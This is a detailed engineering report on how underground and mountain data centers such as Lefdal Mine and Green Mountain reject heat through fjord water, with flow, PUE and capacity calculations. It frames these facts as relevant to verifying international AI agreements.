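# How commercial underground and mountain data centers get rid of their heat

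## How a data center inside rock gets rid of its heat

An underground data center houses its servers in a mine, a mountain hall or a bunker. Companies run such sites in Norway, Sweden and the United States, mostly in spaces that earlier owners dug for mining, ammunition storage or civil defence. They rent the space to customers who want physical security and steady conditions. Nearly all the electricity the computers draw turns into heat, so a hall that takes in one megawatt (MW) of electricity has to get rid of about one megawatt of heat. Pipes, ducts or shafts must carry that heat out through the rock, a process engineers call heat rejection. The heat ends up in a heat sink, which may be a sea, a lake, the outside air or a heating network.

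The heat from underground data centers matters to people who design checks on international AI agreements, because most such agreements depend on finding data centers that a state has not declared. A commentary in War on the Rocks considers computing fairly easy to monitor because data centers and their power sources are visible. An underground site hides the building, but it still needs power and gives off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as facilities shrink, and names cooling equipment as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists infrared satellites and geophysical sensing of underground construction among the possible tools. *Verifying International Agreements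 on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state would more likely evade a treaty underground, or in a disguised industrial building, than on the seabed.

### From chip to heat sink

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat moves through three loops, and the description applies equally well to data centers inside rock and above ground.

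The first loop runs through the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air through the machines and blow it out warm. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push water or a water-glycol mixture through cold plates that sit directly on the processors. Many liquid-cooled halls still need some air cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5% of the processors' heat leaks into the room, along with all the losses of a backup power supply that is 94% efficient. On those assumptions, the room air has to carry a little over 100 kilowatts (kW) of heat for each megawatt of processors.

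The second loop is a closed circuit of water that serves the whole facility. It picks up the heat in a heat exchanger, where heat passes between two fluids through a wall that keeps them from mixing. For air-cooled racks, the exchanger is a coil with a fan behind it. For liquid-cooled racks, it is a cabinet of pumps and plates called a coolant distribution unit. The same water circulates for years, with an occasional flush.

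In the third loop, a heat exchanger is enough if the sink is colder than the water the racks need, because the heat then flows across by itself. This is called free cooling, which means cooling with naturally cold water or air, without running a refrigeration machine. The pumps and fans still use electricity. If the sink is too warm, the site needs a chiller, a refrigeration machine that makes cold water on one side and gives off heat on the other. Its compressor raises the refrigerant to a temperature above that of the sink so that heat will flow out, and the electricity the compressor uses also becomes heat. A chiller that moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity turns 1 MW from the racks into 1.2 MW to dispose of. A chiller in a cavern therefore still needs a sink for the heat from its hot side.

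Most data centers release their heat to the outside air through either a cooling tower or a dry cooler. A cooling tower sprays warm water into a rising stream of air, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The damp air that leaves the tower can form visible fog. A dry cooler blows air over pipes without evaporating any water. Masanet also describes once-through cooling, which is still less common. In this method, a site draws water from a sea, lake or river, warms it in a heat exchanger and returns all of it through an outfall. Data centers can also send their heat to nearby buildings that need heating.

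The walls of a new underground hall absorb some heat at first, and accounts of underground sites, such as TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, often attribute part of the cooling to the naturally cool surroundings. But rock cannot serve as the main heat sink for long, because heat moves through it so slowly that the layer nearest the hall warms up and absorbs less and less.

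### IT power, total power and PUE

IT power is the electricity used by the computers. A site also uses electricity for pumps, fans, chillers and lighting, and loses some in transformers and batteries. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the site's total electricity divided by its IT power. The trade-promotion site Business Norway gives a PUE of 1.15 for Lefdal Mine, a data center in a Norwegian mine. At that ratio, 10 MW of computers would need 11.5 MW in total, including 1.5 MW of overhead. Almost all of the 11.5 MW becomes heat, but the heat from any transformers or fans outdoors doesn't add to the load inside the rock.

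The industry average PUE is higher, at 1.52, according to the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), which draws on a yearly survey of operators. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Someone who knows only a site's power supply can therefore estimate its computer load only within a range. A supply of 15.2 MW would run 10 MW of computers at the average PUE and about 13.2 MW at 1.15.

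Business Norway's PUE of 1.15 is for racks of 5 kW and may not apply to a hall full of AI servers, whose racks Ko and colleagues put at 30 kW to more than 100 kW. A lower PUE can also go with more heat to reject. Chips leak more current as they get hotter, and the extra electricity counts as IT power, the denominator of the ratio. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modelled this effect in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* and found that the coolant temperature with the lowest PUE is often not the one with the lowest total consumption. In San Francisco, with evaporative cooling, total consumption was lowest with water entering the racks at 21°C, even though warmer water would have cut the cooling overhead further.

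### How much water or air a megawatt needs

One formula governs any stream of fluid that carries heat away:

**heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise**

Mass flow is how many kilograms of fluid pass each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the fluid by one degree Celsius, about 4.18 kilojoules for fresh water and 1.0 for air. Temperature rise is how much the fluid warms between entering and leaving.

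Take 1 MW, which is 1,000 kilojoules a second, and a rise of 10°C. For water, 1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 10) gives 23.9 kilograms a second, or about 24 litres. For air the same division gives about 100 kilograms a second, and since a cubic metre of air weighs only some 1.2 kilograms, that comes to about 83 cubic metres. Seawater holds slightly less heat by volume than fresh water (Teague and colleagues use 4.0 megajoules per cubic metre per degree, against 4.18), so a site on the coast needs about 25 litres a second. The flow falls as the permitted rise grows:

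| Temperature rise | Fresh water, litres per second | Seawater, litres per second | Air, cubic metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 48 | 50 | 166 |
| 10°C | 24 | 25 | 83 |
| 20°C | 12 | 12.5 | 41 |

*Flow needed to carry away 1 MW of heat.*

Readers can also use the formula to check the figures operators publish, because any two of heat, flow and temperature rise determine the third. If a company reports a flow of 100 litres of fresh water a second and a temperature rise of 10°C, those figures imply 4.2 MW of heat, even if its brochure gives a different capacity.

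Evaporating a kilogram of water at ordinary outdoor temperatures takes about 2.45 megajoules, so a cooling tower that sheds 1 MW entirely by evaporation loses about 0.4 kilograms of water a second, or 35 tonnes a day. That is about a sixtieth of the flow in the worked example, but the site has to replace the water it loses. Towers also need regular draining because minerals build up in the remaining water.

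Figures from practice fall in the same range. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article for the chip company Nvidia, gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year for conventional sites with cooling towers, or 27 tonnes a day. The figure should be somewhat below 35 tonnes, because part of the heat leaves a tower as warmed air instead of vapour. Water use also varies widely with climate. Zhang and colleagues model a range of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, whereas removing the servers' heat by evaporation alone would take about 1.5. Cold air lowers water use by carrying off more heat without evaporation. Hot, dry climates raise it, and so do chillers, because the tower also has to shed the heat from their compressors.

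Removing a megawatt of heat takes about 24 litres of water a second or 83 cubic metres of air a second, if either warms by 10°C, so a site inside rock needs much larger openings for air than for water. At a modest 1.5 metres a second, the water for one megawatt fits through a pipe 14 centimetres across, and the water for ten megawatts through one of about 45 centimetres. Air at 10 metres a second needs an opening of about 8 square metres for one megawatt and 83 for ten, which means a shaft more than 10 metres wide, plus a second opening of similar size for the incoming air. (This excludes the air that circulates inside an air-cooled hall, which gives up its heat to a water coil and is reused.) A large site without a body of water to use will therefore tend to pipe its heat to dry coolers or cooling towers in the open. The dry coolers still need rows of fans to move 83 cubic metres of air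 a second for every megawatt, at the same 10°C rise.

Pumping 24 litres of water a second up 100 metres takes about 24 kW before pump losses, or 2.4% of the megawatt. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Innovative solutions to reduce cooling needs for data centres* notes that Lefdal Mine does not need high-capacity pumps to lift fjord water to its heat exchangers, because it lies below sea level.

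### Warmer water, more possible sinks

Heat flows unaided only from a warmer body to a colder one, so the maximum temperature of the water that cools the racks determines which heat sinks can be used without a chiller. Air-cooled servers typically take in air at around 25°C, and the water that cools this air has to be colder still. Outside air on a summer afternoon is too warm to cool that water. Cold plates can use warmer water because liquid removes heat from the chip much more effectively than air does. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, classifies liquid-cooled equipment by the temperature of the facility water supplied to it. Ko and colleagues reproduce the classes, which are 17, 27, 32, 40 and 45°C, plus an open-ended class above 45°C.

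AI hardware has now reached the upper end of this scale. Parker reports that Nvidia's Rubin-generation servers, which have no fans and cool every component with liquid, can take coolant at up to 45°C and return it at about 55°C, the same 10°C rise as in the worked example. Masanet shows that, with a 5°C gap between air and coolant, a dry cooler can supply 45°C coolant whenever the outside air is at 40°C or below.

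Zhang and colleagues tested the idea against weather data from 57 cities. With evaporative cooling, free cooling could supply the racks with 33°C water at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone. With dry coolers, the water had to be 49°C for the same result, though 45°C would be enough on 77% of the world's land. Only Abu Dhabi needed water one degree warmer in each case. Zhang and colleagues put the best achievable PUE of current liquid-cooled systems at 1.07 to 1.08, assuming very efficient electrical equipment. Ko and colleagues simulated a mid-sized data center and found a more modest improvement, from 1.43 with air cooling to 1.25 with warm water. Both results come from models, and 45°C is the maximum Nvidia allows, so operators may choose cooler water. Zhang and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether the new chips draw more power at such temperatures.

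Even so, warmer coolant makes more heat sinks usable. A flooded mine at 20°C, a tepid river or summer air can all take heat from a loop at 45°C without a chiller, and heat at 55°C is more useful to a district heating network than heat at 30°C. An inspector can therefore no longer treat the lack of a chiller plant or cooling towers as good evidence that a site is small. Warmer coolant also allows a larger temperature rise in the outside air or water, so less flow is needed, but the site must still get rid of all its heat.

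Where the heat ends up varies among commercial sites, and the operators of four of them have published enough to trace its route. Lefdal Mine pipes fjord water into the mine. Green Mountain, in a former ammunition store on the Norwegian coast, also uses a fjord. Iron Mountain's site in western Pennsylvania has no sea to draw on, so it combines an underground lake with a chiller plant on the surface. Pionen, a bunker in Stockholm, used cooling towers before it began supplying heat to the city's heating network. Mines and tunnels without cold water nearby are harder to cool, but they need to be considered because a state looking for underground space will not always find it beside a fjord. Only power in use produces heat, but most capacity figures for all these places come from the operators, who may also mean equipment already installed or power the site could hold one day.

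## Lefdal Mine, Norway: fjord water piped into a mine

Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine beside Nordfjord, on Norway's west coast. Its customers include Mercedes-Benz, the AI cloud company Taiga Cloud and Sigma2, the state-owned company that runs Norway's research supercomputers. Seawater carries the servers' heat out to the fjord, so the site has no cooling towers.

### The mine

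The site lies 60 m below sea level and 700 m inside the mountain, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a repost of Charlotte Trueman's article for the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, which she wrote after a visit. On Level 3, the main level of several, a tunnel about 300 m long connects 14 side halls. The company calls the tunnel the avenue and the halls streets. The streets are 30 to 100 m long, 13 m wide and 16 m high, according to Mats Andersson's *The Norwegian Solution*, a set of sales slides from 2021. The whole mine measures 500 m by 350 m and is 160 m deep, with a 2 km spiral.

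Level 1 holds the power and network equipment. Trueman describes data halls on Levels 2 and 3. But 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, reports that the mine has six levels and that only one is in use for data center capacity. 3i has good reason to be accurate when writing to its own shareholders, so Level 2 was probably still empty or under construction.

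The streets hold free-standing structures. The first customers used 40-foot containers from the German manufacturer Rittal, each with 50 to 300 kW of equipment. Newer customers use purpose-built halls of up to three storeys. Andersson's slides list the standard hall as 12 m wide and 4 m high. Trueman gives a floor area of up to 800 square metres, which would make such a hall 67 m long, and three storeys of it would fit under a 16 m roof. Trueman reverses the width and height, but a hall 4 m wide would have to be 200 m long to reach that floor area, twice the length of the longest street.

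Each hall provides 10 to 15 MW, and Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* reports plans to raise the typical 10 MW to 30 MW. On a single level, one hall in each of the 14 streets would total 140 MW at 10 MW per hall, or 420 MW at 30 MW. Both totals are upper limits because some streets are too short for a full-sized hall. An inspector can still infer very little about the computing inside a cavern from its size. Andersson told Capacity that power supply limits Lefdal more than space does.

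Little of this is visible from the road. Andersson, now the company's chief commercial officer, told Trueman that a data center like this would normally be a big gray building in the neighbours' way, "but we're hidden". Andersson was referring to the view and the lack of local complaints. The company publishes its address, names its customers and gives journalists tours.

### From the fjord to the halls and back

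Two pipelines, A and B, bring seawater from the fjord to the heat exchangers. Andersson labels the arrangement 2N, meaning there are two complete sets of equipment and either can carry the full load if the other fails. The seawater cools fresh water in the exchangers but never reaches the computers, so their pipework isn't exposed to salt.

Two closed freshwater loops, also labelled A and B, carry cold water from the exchangers to each data hall, where it arrives under a raised floor, and return the warmed water to the exchangers. The operator had to fill these loops only once. Air-cooled halls can handle up to 50 kW per rack, and Trueman reports that liquid-cooling equipment for 300 kW per rack is available.

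The warmed seawater returns to the fjord. Nothing is added to it, according to *Northern Data AG*, a directory page that summarises the operator's description. The system uses once-through cooling and provides free cooling all year.

In 2021 the seawater came in at 9°C and left at 20°C. More recent descriptions give an intake temperature of 8°C. The fresh water has to be slightly warmer than the seawater that cools it, so the racks probably receive water at about 10°C, much colder than the 45°C that the newest AI servers accept. The operator could therefore let the seawater leave much warmer, and according to Andersson's slides the 20°C "will increase".

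The company guarantees its PUE of 1.15, and ABB, which supplied the electrical equipment, gives a range of 1.08 to 1.15. Andersson's slides appear to list 1.10 for customers without a battery-backed power supply. If so, about a third of the overhead comes from batteries and their electronics rather than cooling.

### How deep is the intake?

Descriptions of Lefdal usually mention a very deep fjord. Andersson and Trueman both put the fjord's depth at 500 m and ABB puts it at 565 m, but the pipe need not reach the bottom. One account, iGuRu's *Norway Lefdal Mine data center*, a short piece on a Greek technology site, gives the depth of the intake itself as 500 m. This matches the rounded depth of the fjord, so the writer may well have confused the two.

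The water temperature doesn't show how deep Lefdal's intake is, because Norwegian coastal water is already that cold at much shallower depths. Pipelife's *A milestone in sustainable aquaculture*, a supplier's account of a fish-processing plant, puts the water at 100 m at 6 to 8°C all year. The same company's *Seawater heating cooling* describes a fjord intake at 60 m with water at around 8°C in every season. An intake at 60 to 100 m could therefore supply water at the temperature Lefdal reports, and the actual intake depth remains unknown.

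Intake depth makes almost no difference to the cost of pumping, because the pressure of the surrounding water raises water in the pipe to sea level without a pump. Depth matters more for the seabed survey, since a pipe from 500 m down would probably be much longer than one from 60 m.

### How much seawater, and how many exchangers

By the heat formula, each cubic metre of seawater that warms by 11°C removes about 44 megajoules. Removing 80 MW therefore takes about 1.8 cubic metres of seawater a second (80 ÷ 44), enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 23 minutes. At 1.5 metres a second, the water would fit through one pipe 1.25 m across, or two pipes just under 90 cm across.

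If the 80 MW refers to IT power alone, the overhead raises the heat to as much as 92 MW and the flow to 2.1 cubic metres a second. Pipe size alone is a poor guide to how much heat a site rejects, because the heat also depends on how warm the seawater is when it leaves. If it left at 40°C instead of 20°C, 80 MW would need only 0.65 cubic metres a second, and the original 1.8 cubic metres a second could carry away 225 MW.

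Level 3 has twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, or 90 MW of installed cooling capacity. Whether that is enough depends on whether the 80 MW quoted for the computers is IT power alone or everything the site draws. If it is IT power alone, the total at a PUE of 1.15 is 92 MW, slightly more than the exchangers can handle. They may still be able to carry the load, because some of the overhead never enters the freshwater loops (seawater pumps, for instance, warm the seawater directly), but the site would have no spare exchanger. If the 80 MW covers everything, the computers use about 70 MW, and the operator could take one exchanger out of service and still have 82.5 MW of cooling capacity.

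Neither reading allows for a full second set of exchangers at 80 MW. In his 2021 slides, Andersson listed Level 3 as 40 MW at Tier III or 80 MW "non-redundant". Tier III is an Uptime Institute rating for sites where staff can take any component out for maintenance without shutting down the computers. The iGuRu account also mentions a 45 MW cooling plant on Level 3 in the first phase, which is the capacity of exactly six exchangers. The twelve units most likely form two sets of six. Either set could then cool about 40 MW with the other in reserve, and both together could cool about 80 MW with little or nothing in reserve.

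An estimate of Lefdal's load based on the number of exchangers could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, depending on whether the operator keeps half of them idle. The 7.5 MW rating also holds only for particular temperatures. Heat crosses an exchanger faster when the temperature difference between the two streams is larger, so the same twelve units could move more than 90 MW if the racks returned hotter water.

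### Does a site below sea level need large pumps?

ABB and the International Institute of Refrigeration both say that Lefdal doesn't need high-capacity pumps because it is below sea level. They are right that the fjord water doesn't have to be lifted to the mine, but they overstate how much pumping this saves.

Seawater flows by gravity to a heat exchanger 60 m below sea level, then has to rise back to the fjord. If the pipe stays full and closed from intake to outfall, the column of water going down balances the column coming up, so the pumps have to overcome only friction in the pipes and exchangers. The pipework in the mine has to withstand about 6 bar of pressure from the water above it.

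An open system shows how much this balance is worth. Suppose the seawater ran into an open basin in the mine and the operator had to pump all of it back up. Lifting 2 cubic metres a second by 60 m takes

**2 × 1,025 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 1.2 million watts**

where 1,025 is the weight of a cubic metre of seawater in kilograms and 9.81 is the acceleration of gravity. With pumps that are 75% efficient, the electricity comes to about 1.6 MW. That is 2% of an 80 MW load, and it would add 0.02 to the PUE. Friction in a closed system costs less. If it were equivalent to a lift of 15 m, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the pumps would draw about 0.4 MW.

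So Lefdal still needs high-capacity pumps that can move about 2 cubic metres a second, but they don't have to push the water uphill. A mine well above the fjord would lose much of this advantage, because a falling column of water can draw more water over a rise of only about 10 m before the pressure at the top gets too low. Even then, the penalty for a 60 m lift would be around 2%. A height difference of some tens of metres above or below the shore therefore doesn't rule out a cavern as a large underground site that a state could cool with seawater.

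### What "80 MW" means

Operators, suppliers and journalists have given figures for Lefdal's capacity ranging from 10 to 200 MW, often in the same article. In an account written in 2018 or later, ABB put the site's capacity at 10 MW and expected it to reach 200 MW within three years. Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund* also gave 10 MW in 2020, alongside a possible IT load of 200 MW. The expansion took much longer than planned.

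In April 2023 the company connected the mine to the regional 132-kilovolt network, which raised the available power from 20 to 80 MW, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* (2023). Current customers had reserved 20 MW, leaving 60 MW for new ones. The company installed the new transformers, in 30 MW modules, in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. It also had the last stretch of the grid reinforced to 200 MW, with separate entry points and drilled passages to the transformers. Transformers for a connection of this size normally stand outdoors, but at Lefdal water or ventilation also has to carry their heat out of the mountain.

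DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* covered the same expansion and described the site as potentially Europe's largest, with 200 MW and 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls. That is 1,600 square metres per hall, but the longest street has a floor of 1,300. The total must therefore include more than one storey, and it is the mine's potential floor area.

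In December 2025 Trueman wrote that "a total of 80MW of capacity is being utilized", with 10% set aside for the Norwegian government. Three months later, 3i Infrastructure reported 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under contract and under construction. These add up to exactly 80 MW, so "utilized" almost certainly meant sold, and less than half of the 80 MW was running.

Even the 37 MW may overstate the heat, because 3i Infrastructure describes Lefdal's contracts as availability-based, which normally means customers pay for the power reserved for them whether or not they use it. The company also doesn't say whether the figure includes cooling or only the computers. 3i Infrastructure (2026) gave no new capacity figure when it announced that the sale had closed on 28 August 2026. Trueman reports that a new hall takes about 12 months from contract to deployment, so some of the 43 MW may have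 started up since March. The site's operating capacity in late 2026 was therefore between 37 and 80 MW.

The second and third phases are only planned. The second would put 120 MW on Level 2, and the company hopes to add a third phase of 200 MW on Level 4. In 2021 it intended to build on Level 4 first. All three phases would total 400 MW. The mine has two grid supplies, each expandable to 200 MW, so running all three phases would use both at full capacity and leave no backup. The first two phases total 200 MW, which either supply could carry alone once expanded.

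| Capacity | Status | Seawater needed at an 11°C rise, cubic metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 37 MW | In operation, March 2026 | 0.84 |
| 80 MW | In operation or under construction, March 2026 | 1.8 |
| 200 MW | Possible, with Level 2 built | 4.5 |
| 400 MW | Possible, with Levels 2 and 4 built | 9.1 |

*Lefdal's capacity figures and the seawater flow each would need if the figure were the total heat.*

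The Lefdal mine had an 80 MW power connection in 2023 but was using less than half of that three years later. Anyone estimating its computing from the connection, and assuming full use, would have overestimated the load by a factor of about two. That error is much larger than any uncertainty over PUE.

Olivia, the best-documented computer in the mine, uses a very small share of the site's power. Sigma2 inaugurated this supercomputer for research and AI in June 2025. It has 304 Nvidia GH200 chips and 64,512 conventional processor cores, and Trueman gives its power consumption as 219 kW. That is 0.6% of the 37 MW in operation and 0.3% of the 80 MW, and about 5 litres of seawater a second would carry the heat away. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because 219 kW comes to 720 watts per Nvidia chip, which leaves little or nothing for the conventional processors. The published number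 most likely covers only the Nvidia part of the machine during a benchmark run. Even if Olivia used twice as much power, nearly all of the site's heat would still come from customers who publish much less about their equipment.

### The fish farm and the outfall

Lefdal has planned for years to send its warm water to Sjømatstaden, a salmon-farming project a few miles away. Water at 20°C is too cool to heat buildings directly, but it suits fish. In 2021 Andersson described a supply of 50 gigawatt-hours of heat a year, rising to 700. The heat would help raise 6 million young salmon a year, produce 15,000 tonnes of grown fish, and dry the sludge from the tanks.

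Supplying 50 gigawatt-hours a year takes an average of 5.7 MW, which even the 10 MW site of 2020 could have provided at full load. Supplying 700 gigawatt-hours would take 80 MW continuously, which is all the heat from a full Level 3, with no losses. Trueman reports a more recent and much lower target, an expected reuse of 20 to 25%. At 80 MW, that would be 16 to 20 MW, or 140 to 175 gigawatt-hours a year.

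Accounts differ on whether the heat supply to the salmon farm exists yet. Capacity describes it as already running, with all the heated water going to the farm. Trueman, who visited in September 2025, wrote that the company was still working on the scheme with the government and needed approval. Her account is more specific, and Andersson used the phrase "once we have completed that" when he spoke to her about it. The farm was therefore almost certainly not taking heat at the end of 2025, and 3i Infrastructure did not mention the scheme in either of its 2026 announcements. Until someone builds it, all the warm seawater goes straight back to the fjord. Even afterwards, much of the heat would probably still reach the fjord, but in cooler water and at a different place.

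The discharge is the least documented part of the system, but Norwegian authorities do regulate cooling water from data centers. Statsforvalteren's *Tillatelse etter forurensningsloven*, a permit that a county governor's office issued under the pollution control act, covers a data center in Sauda that releases its cooling water into the lake Storlivatnet. The office had to consider whether the discharge would worsen the lake's ecological condition, which the rules forbid unless the case qualifies for an exemption.

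Neither a comparable permit for Lefdal nor any measurement at its outfall is readily available to the public. The 20°C figure comes from the operator and is five years old, from when the site was much smaller. Measuring the flow and temperature at the outfall would give the actual heat output. At an 11°C rise, for example, a flow of 0.84 cubic metres a second would mean that the site was rejecting 37 MW, and half that flow would mean that its customers were using only half of their capacity.

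## Green Mountain, Norway: fjord water in a former ammunition store

Green Mountain's first data center is inside a mountain on Rennesøy, an island near Stavanger in south-west Norway. The company calls the site SVG-Rennesøy or SVG1, and it appears in older descriptions as DC1-Stavanger. Seawater carries the heat away, as at Lefdal, but the site is much smaller and its cooling plant is outside the mountain, on a quay beside the fjord.

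### The halls

NATO built the ammunition store in 1964 with three halls, and in 1994 doubled its capacity to hold mines and torpedoes, according to an article in the trade magazine Mission Critical. NATO left in 1997. The Norwegian navy went on using part of the store, the armed forces sold it to the municipality in 2009, and Green Mountain took a long lease from January 2010, according to *Planbeskrivelse med konsekvensutredning, Hodne Næringsområde* (Byrkjedal, 2016), a report written for the area's rezoning. The data center opened in 2013.

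The site has six halls with concrete buildings inside them. Green Mountain's page about the site, *SVG-Rennesøy*, lists two storeys in all six halls and a total space of 23,000 square metres. *Ringvirkninger av Green Mountain sitt datasenter på Rennesøy* (Aslesen, Gierløff and colleagues, 2024), an economic study that the company commissioned, lists only three halls with two storeys and 10,711 square metres of data center space. The company's page probably describes the site as it would be when full.

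The company has fitted out the halls gradually. In 2020 it turned one of them from a bare cave into a 2.5 MW data center in nine months, according to Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands its mountain hall data centre in Norway*. It had already started work to double that to 5 MW. The hall covers about 1,800 square metres, including equipment in the tunnels. Six 5 MW halls would provide 30 MW, whereas a single hall at Lefdal provides 10 to 15 MW.

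### How the cooling works

The seawater comes from 100 m down in the fjord, where it stays at 8°C all year. Older company text on Baxtel's directory page, *Green Mountain SVG1-Rennesøy*, gives the same steady temperature for any depth below 75 m, so the intake is deeper than this temperature requires.

Green Mountain says that gravity brings the water in, and the text on Baxtel adds that this uses no energy. Both claims are true only for the water's path from the fjord to a cold-water basin at the site. A pipe connects the two, so when pumps draw water from the basin and its level drops slightly below the fjord's, more cold water flows in. Gravity cannot lift the water above sea level, though, and according to Byrkjedal the quay is 2.5 m above the sea and the data halls are considerably higher. Pumps therefore have to push the seawater through the heat exchangers, and other pumps have to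 circulate water between the exchangers and the halls.

None of this takes much electricity. Raising half a cubic metre of seawater a second by 5 m would take about 34 kW with 75% efficient pumps, or around 0.1% of a 26 MW load, not counting friction. The halls' circuit is closed, like Lefdal's, so their height hardly affects the pumping power. An operator can therefore cool halls well above the sea, as long as the heat exchangers stay near the shore and the pipes can take the pressure.

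DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026), a law firm's account of the conversion, confirms that the seawater cools a closed circuit through heat exchangers. These are almost certainly in the cooling plant that Byrkjedal shows on the quay. Probably only the closed circuit runs through the tunnels at Rennesøy, unlike at Lefdal, where pipelines carry seawater deep into the mine.

In 2016 the company wanted a second cooling plant. Byrkjedal's report places it in a pocket blasted into the cliff between two tunnel entrances, to avoid falling rocks and spare the heathland above. The company may never have built it. *Svar på forvaltningsmelding* (Follaug, 2025), a letter from the company's sustainability chief to the county governor's office, mentions only one cooling station.

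The cooling station, pipes and pumps are fully duplicated. Inside the mountain, the contractor had to fit the pipework around existing structures and into a cramped space under the floor. It joined the pipes with mechanical couplings instead of welding them, so Green Mountain could extend the circuit as customers arrived and did not have to decide the position of every future rack in 2012.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company added 5 MW of cooling capacity with units from Vertiv, Mission Critical reported. Vertiv calls them chilled-water units, but they are coils with fans at the edges of the server rooms and do not chill the water themselves. The 5 MW matches the hall the company was enlarging at the time, so the units were probably for that hall.

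Rennesøy appears to have no backup chillers. In its pollution permit application, *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), Green Mountain says it has no external refrigeration machines because seawater does the cooling. The only refrigeration equipment it lists is dehumidifiers and a few small heat pumps in the ventilation system. The site relies on its duplicate seawater system for protection against failure.

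| Part | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Seawater intake | In the fjord, at a depth of 100 m |
| Cold-water basin | At or below sea level, probably by the quay |
| Cooling plant, almost certainly with the heat exchangers | On the quay, outside the rock |
| Closed water circuit | From the quay through the tunnels to the halls |
| Room coolers | Inside the halls |
| Ten diesel generators for power cuts, each with a chimney | Outside the rock |
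| Outfall | In the fjord |

*Where the parts of the Rennesøy site stand.*

### Temperatures and PUE

Data Centre Magazine's *Colocation Crustaceans* (2021) reported that seawater came in at 8°C and went back to the fjord at 20°C, a rise of 12°C. In 2025 Follaug gave the rise as 10°C, which would put the outflow at about 18°C. At that smaller rise, the site now needs 20% more seawater per megawatt than the 2021 figures imply.

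Green Mountain gives the average PUE as 1.18, and Baxtel lists the same number, well below the industry average of 1.52 but slightly above the 1.15 that Lefdal guarantees. A PUE of 1.18 does not support former chief executive Tor Kristian Gyland's statement to Mission Critical that Rennesøy was the most energy-efficient data center in the world. Cold seawater removes the need for chillers but does not reduce losses in transformers and batteries. The site also runs a ventilation system that lowers the oxygen in the air to prevent fires.

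DLA Piper also says the cold rock reduces the need for cooling, but the rock's contribution must be small once the halls have been running for years.

### Capacity and flow

The company's older text on Baxtel describes a design that it could expand to 26 MW. By the heat formula, with seawater at 4.0 megajoules per cubic metre per degree, 26 MW at a 12°C rise needs

**26 ÷ (4.0 × 12) ≈ 0.54 cubic metres a second**

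A single pipe 68 cm across could carry that flow at 1.5 metres a second. With the 10°C rise of 2025, the flow would be 0.65 cubic metres a second.

Cloudscene's later directory page, *SVG-Rennesoy*, raises the design to "up to 2 x 26MW" and lists the total power as 52 MW. That is probably a misreading, because Green Mountain's own page gives a maximum IT capacity of 25 MW. Much of the site is duplicated, so "2 x 26MW" may well mean two 26 MW supplies, either of which could carry the whole load.

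Aslesen and colleagues put the installed capacity lower, at 16.5 MW in October 2024, and expected it to reach 29 MW in 2029. At a PUE of 1.18, a 29 MW supply would run 24.6 MW of computers, so the forecast and the company's 25 MW almost certainly refer to the same finished site. The 16.5 MW supply would run about 14 MW of computers.

| Capacity | Status | Flow at a 12°C rise, m³ per second | Flow at a 10°C rise, m³ per second |
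|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 MW | Installed, October 2024 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 26 MW | Original design | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 29 MW | Expected in 2029 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 52 MW | Listed by Cloudscene, probably in error | 1.1 | 1.3 |

*Rennesøy's capacity figures and the seawater flow each would need if the figure were the total heat.*

Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Tillatelse til virksomhet etter forurensningsloven* (2026), the permit the county governor's office issued in March, limits the cooling water to 1,300 cubic metres an hour and its temperature rise to 10°C. These limits cap the heat that can go into the fjord at 14.4 MW, which is just enough for 14 MW of computers but not for all 16.5 MW. The remaining overhead would have to be removed another way, such as through the ventilation air, or the site would have to run below full capacity. Reaching 29 MW would take about twice the permitted flow,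 so the company would need a new permit.

The permit sets a maximum and doesn't show how much heat the site actually gives off. Follaug's letter gave the normal operating load and flow, but the company blacked out both figures in the public version.

Green Mountain has also raised its estimate of the site's capacity. In 2016 it expected to use 15 MW with the site fully built out. By 2024 it was using more than that and planning for almost twice as much. There is no sign that it added any halls in between, so most of the increase must come from fitting more power into the same space.

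### A lobster farm that did not open, and a trout farm that did

In 2021 Green Mountain agreed to supply its warm seawater to Norwegian Lobster Farm, a company that had spent years trying to raise lobsters on land. Lobsters grow best at 20°C, the temperature of the outflow at the time, so the water could have gone straight to the tanks. DCD's *Crustacean cultivation* explains that lobsters are expensive to farm because they eat each other and need individual pens. Free heat would have cut one of the main costs. According to Computer Weekly's *Green Mountain signs datacentre waste heat reuse agreement with Norwegian lobster farm*, construction next to the data center was due to start later that year. Gyland said that district heating made no sense in such a thinly populated area.

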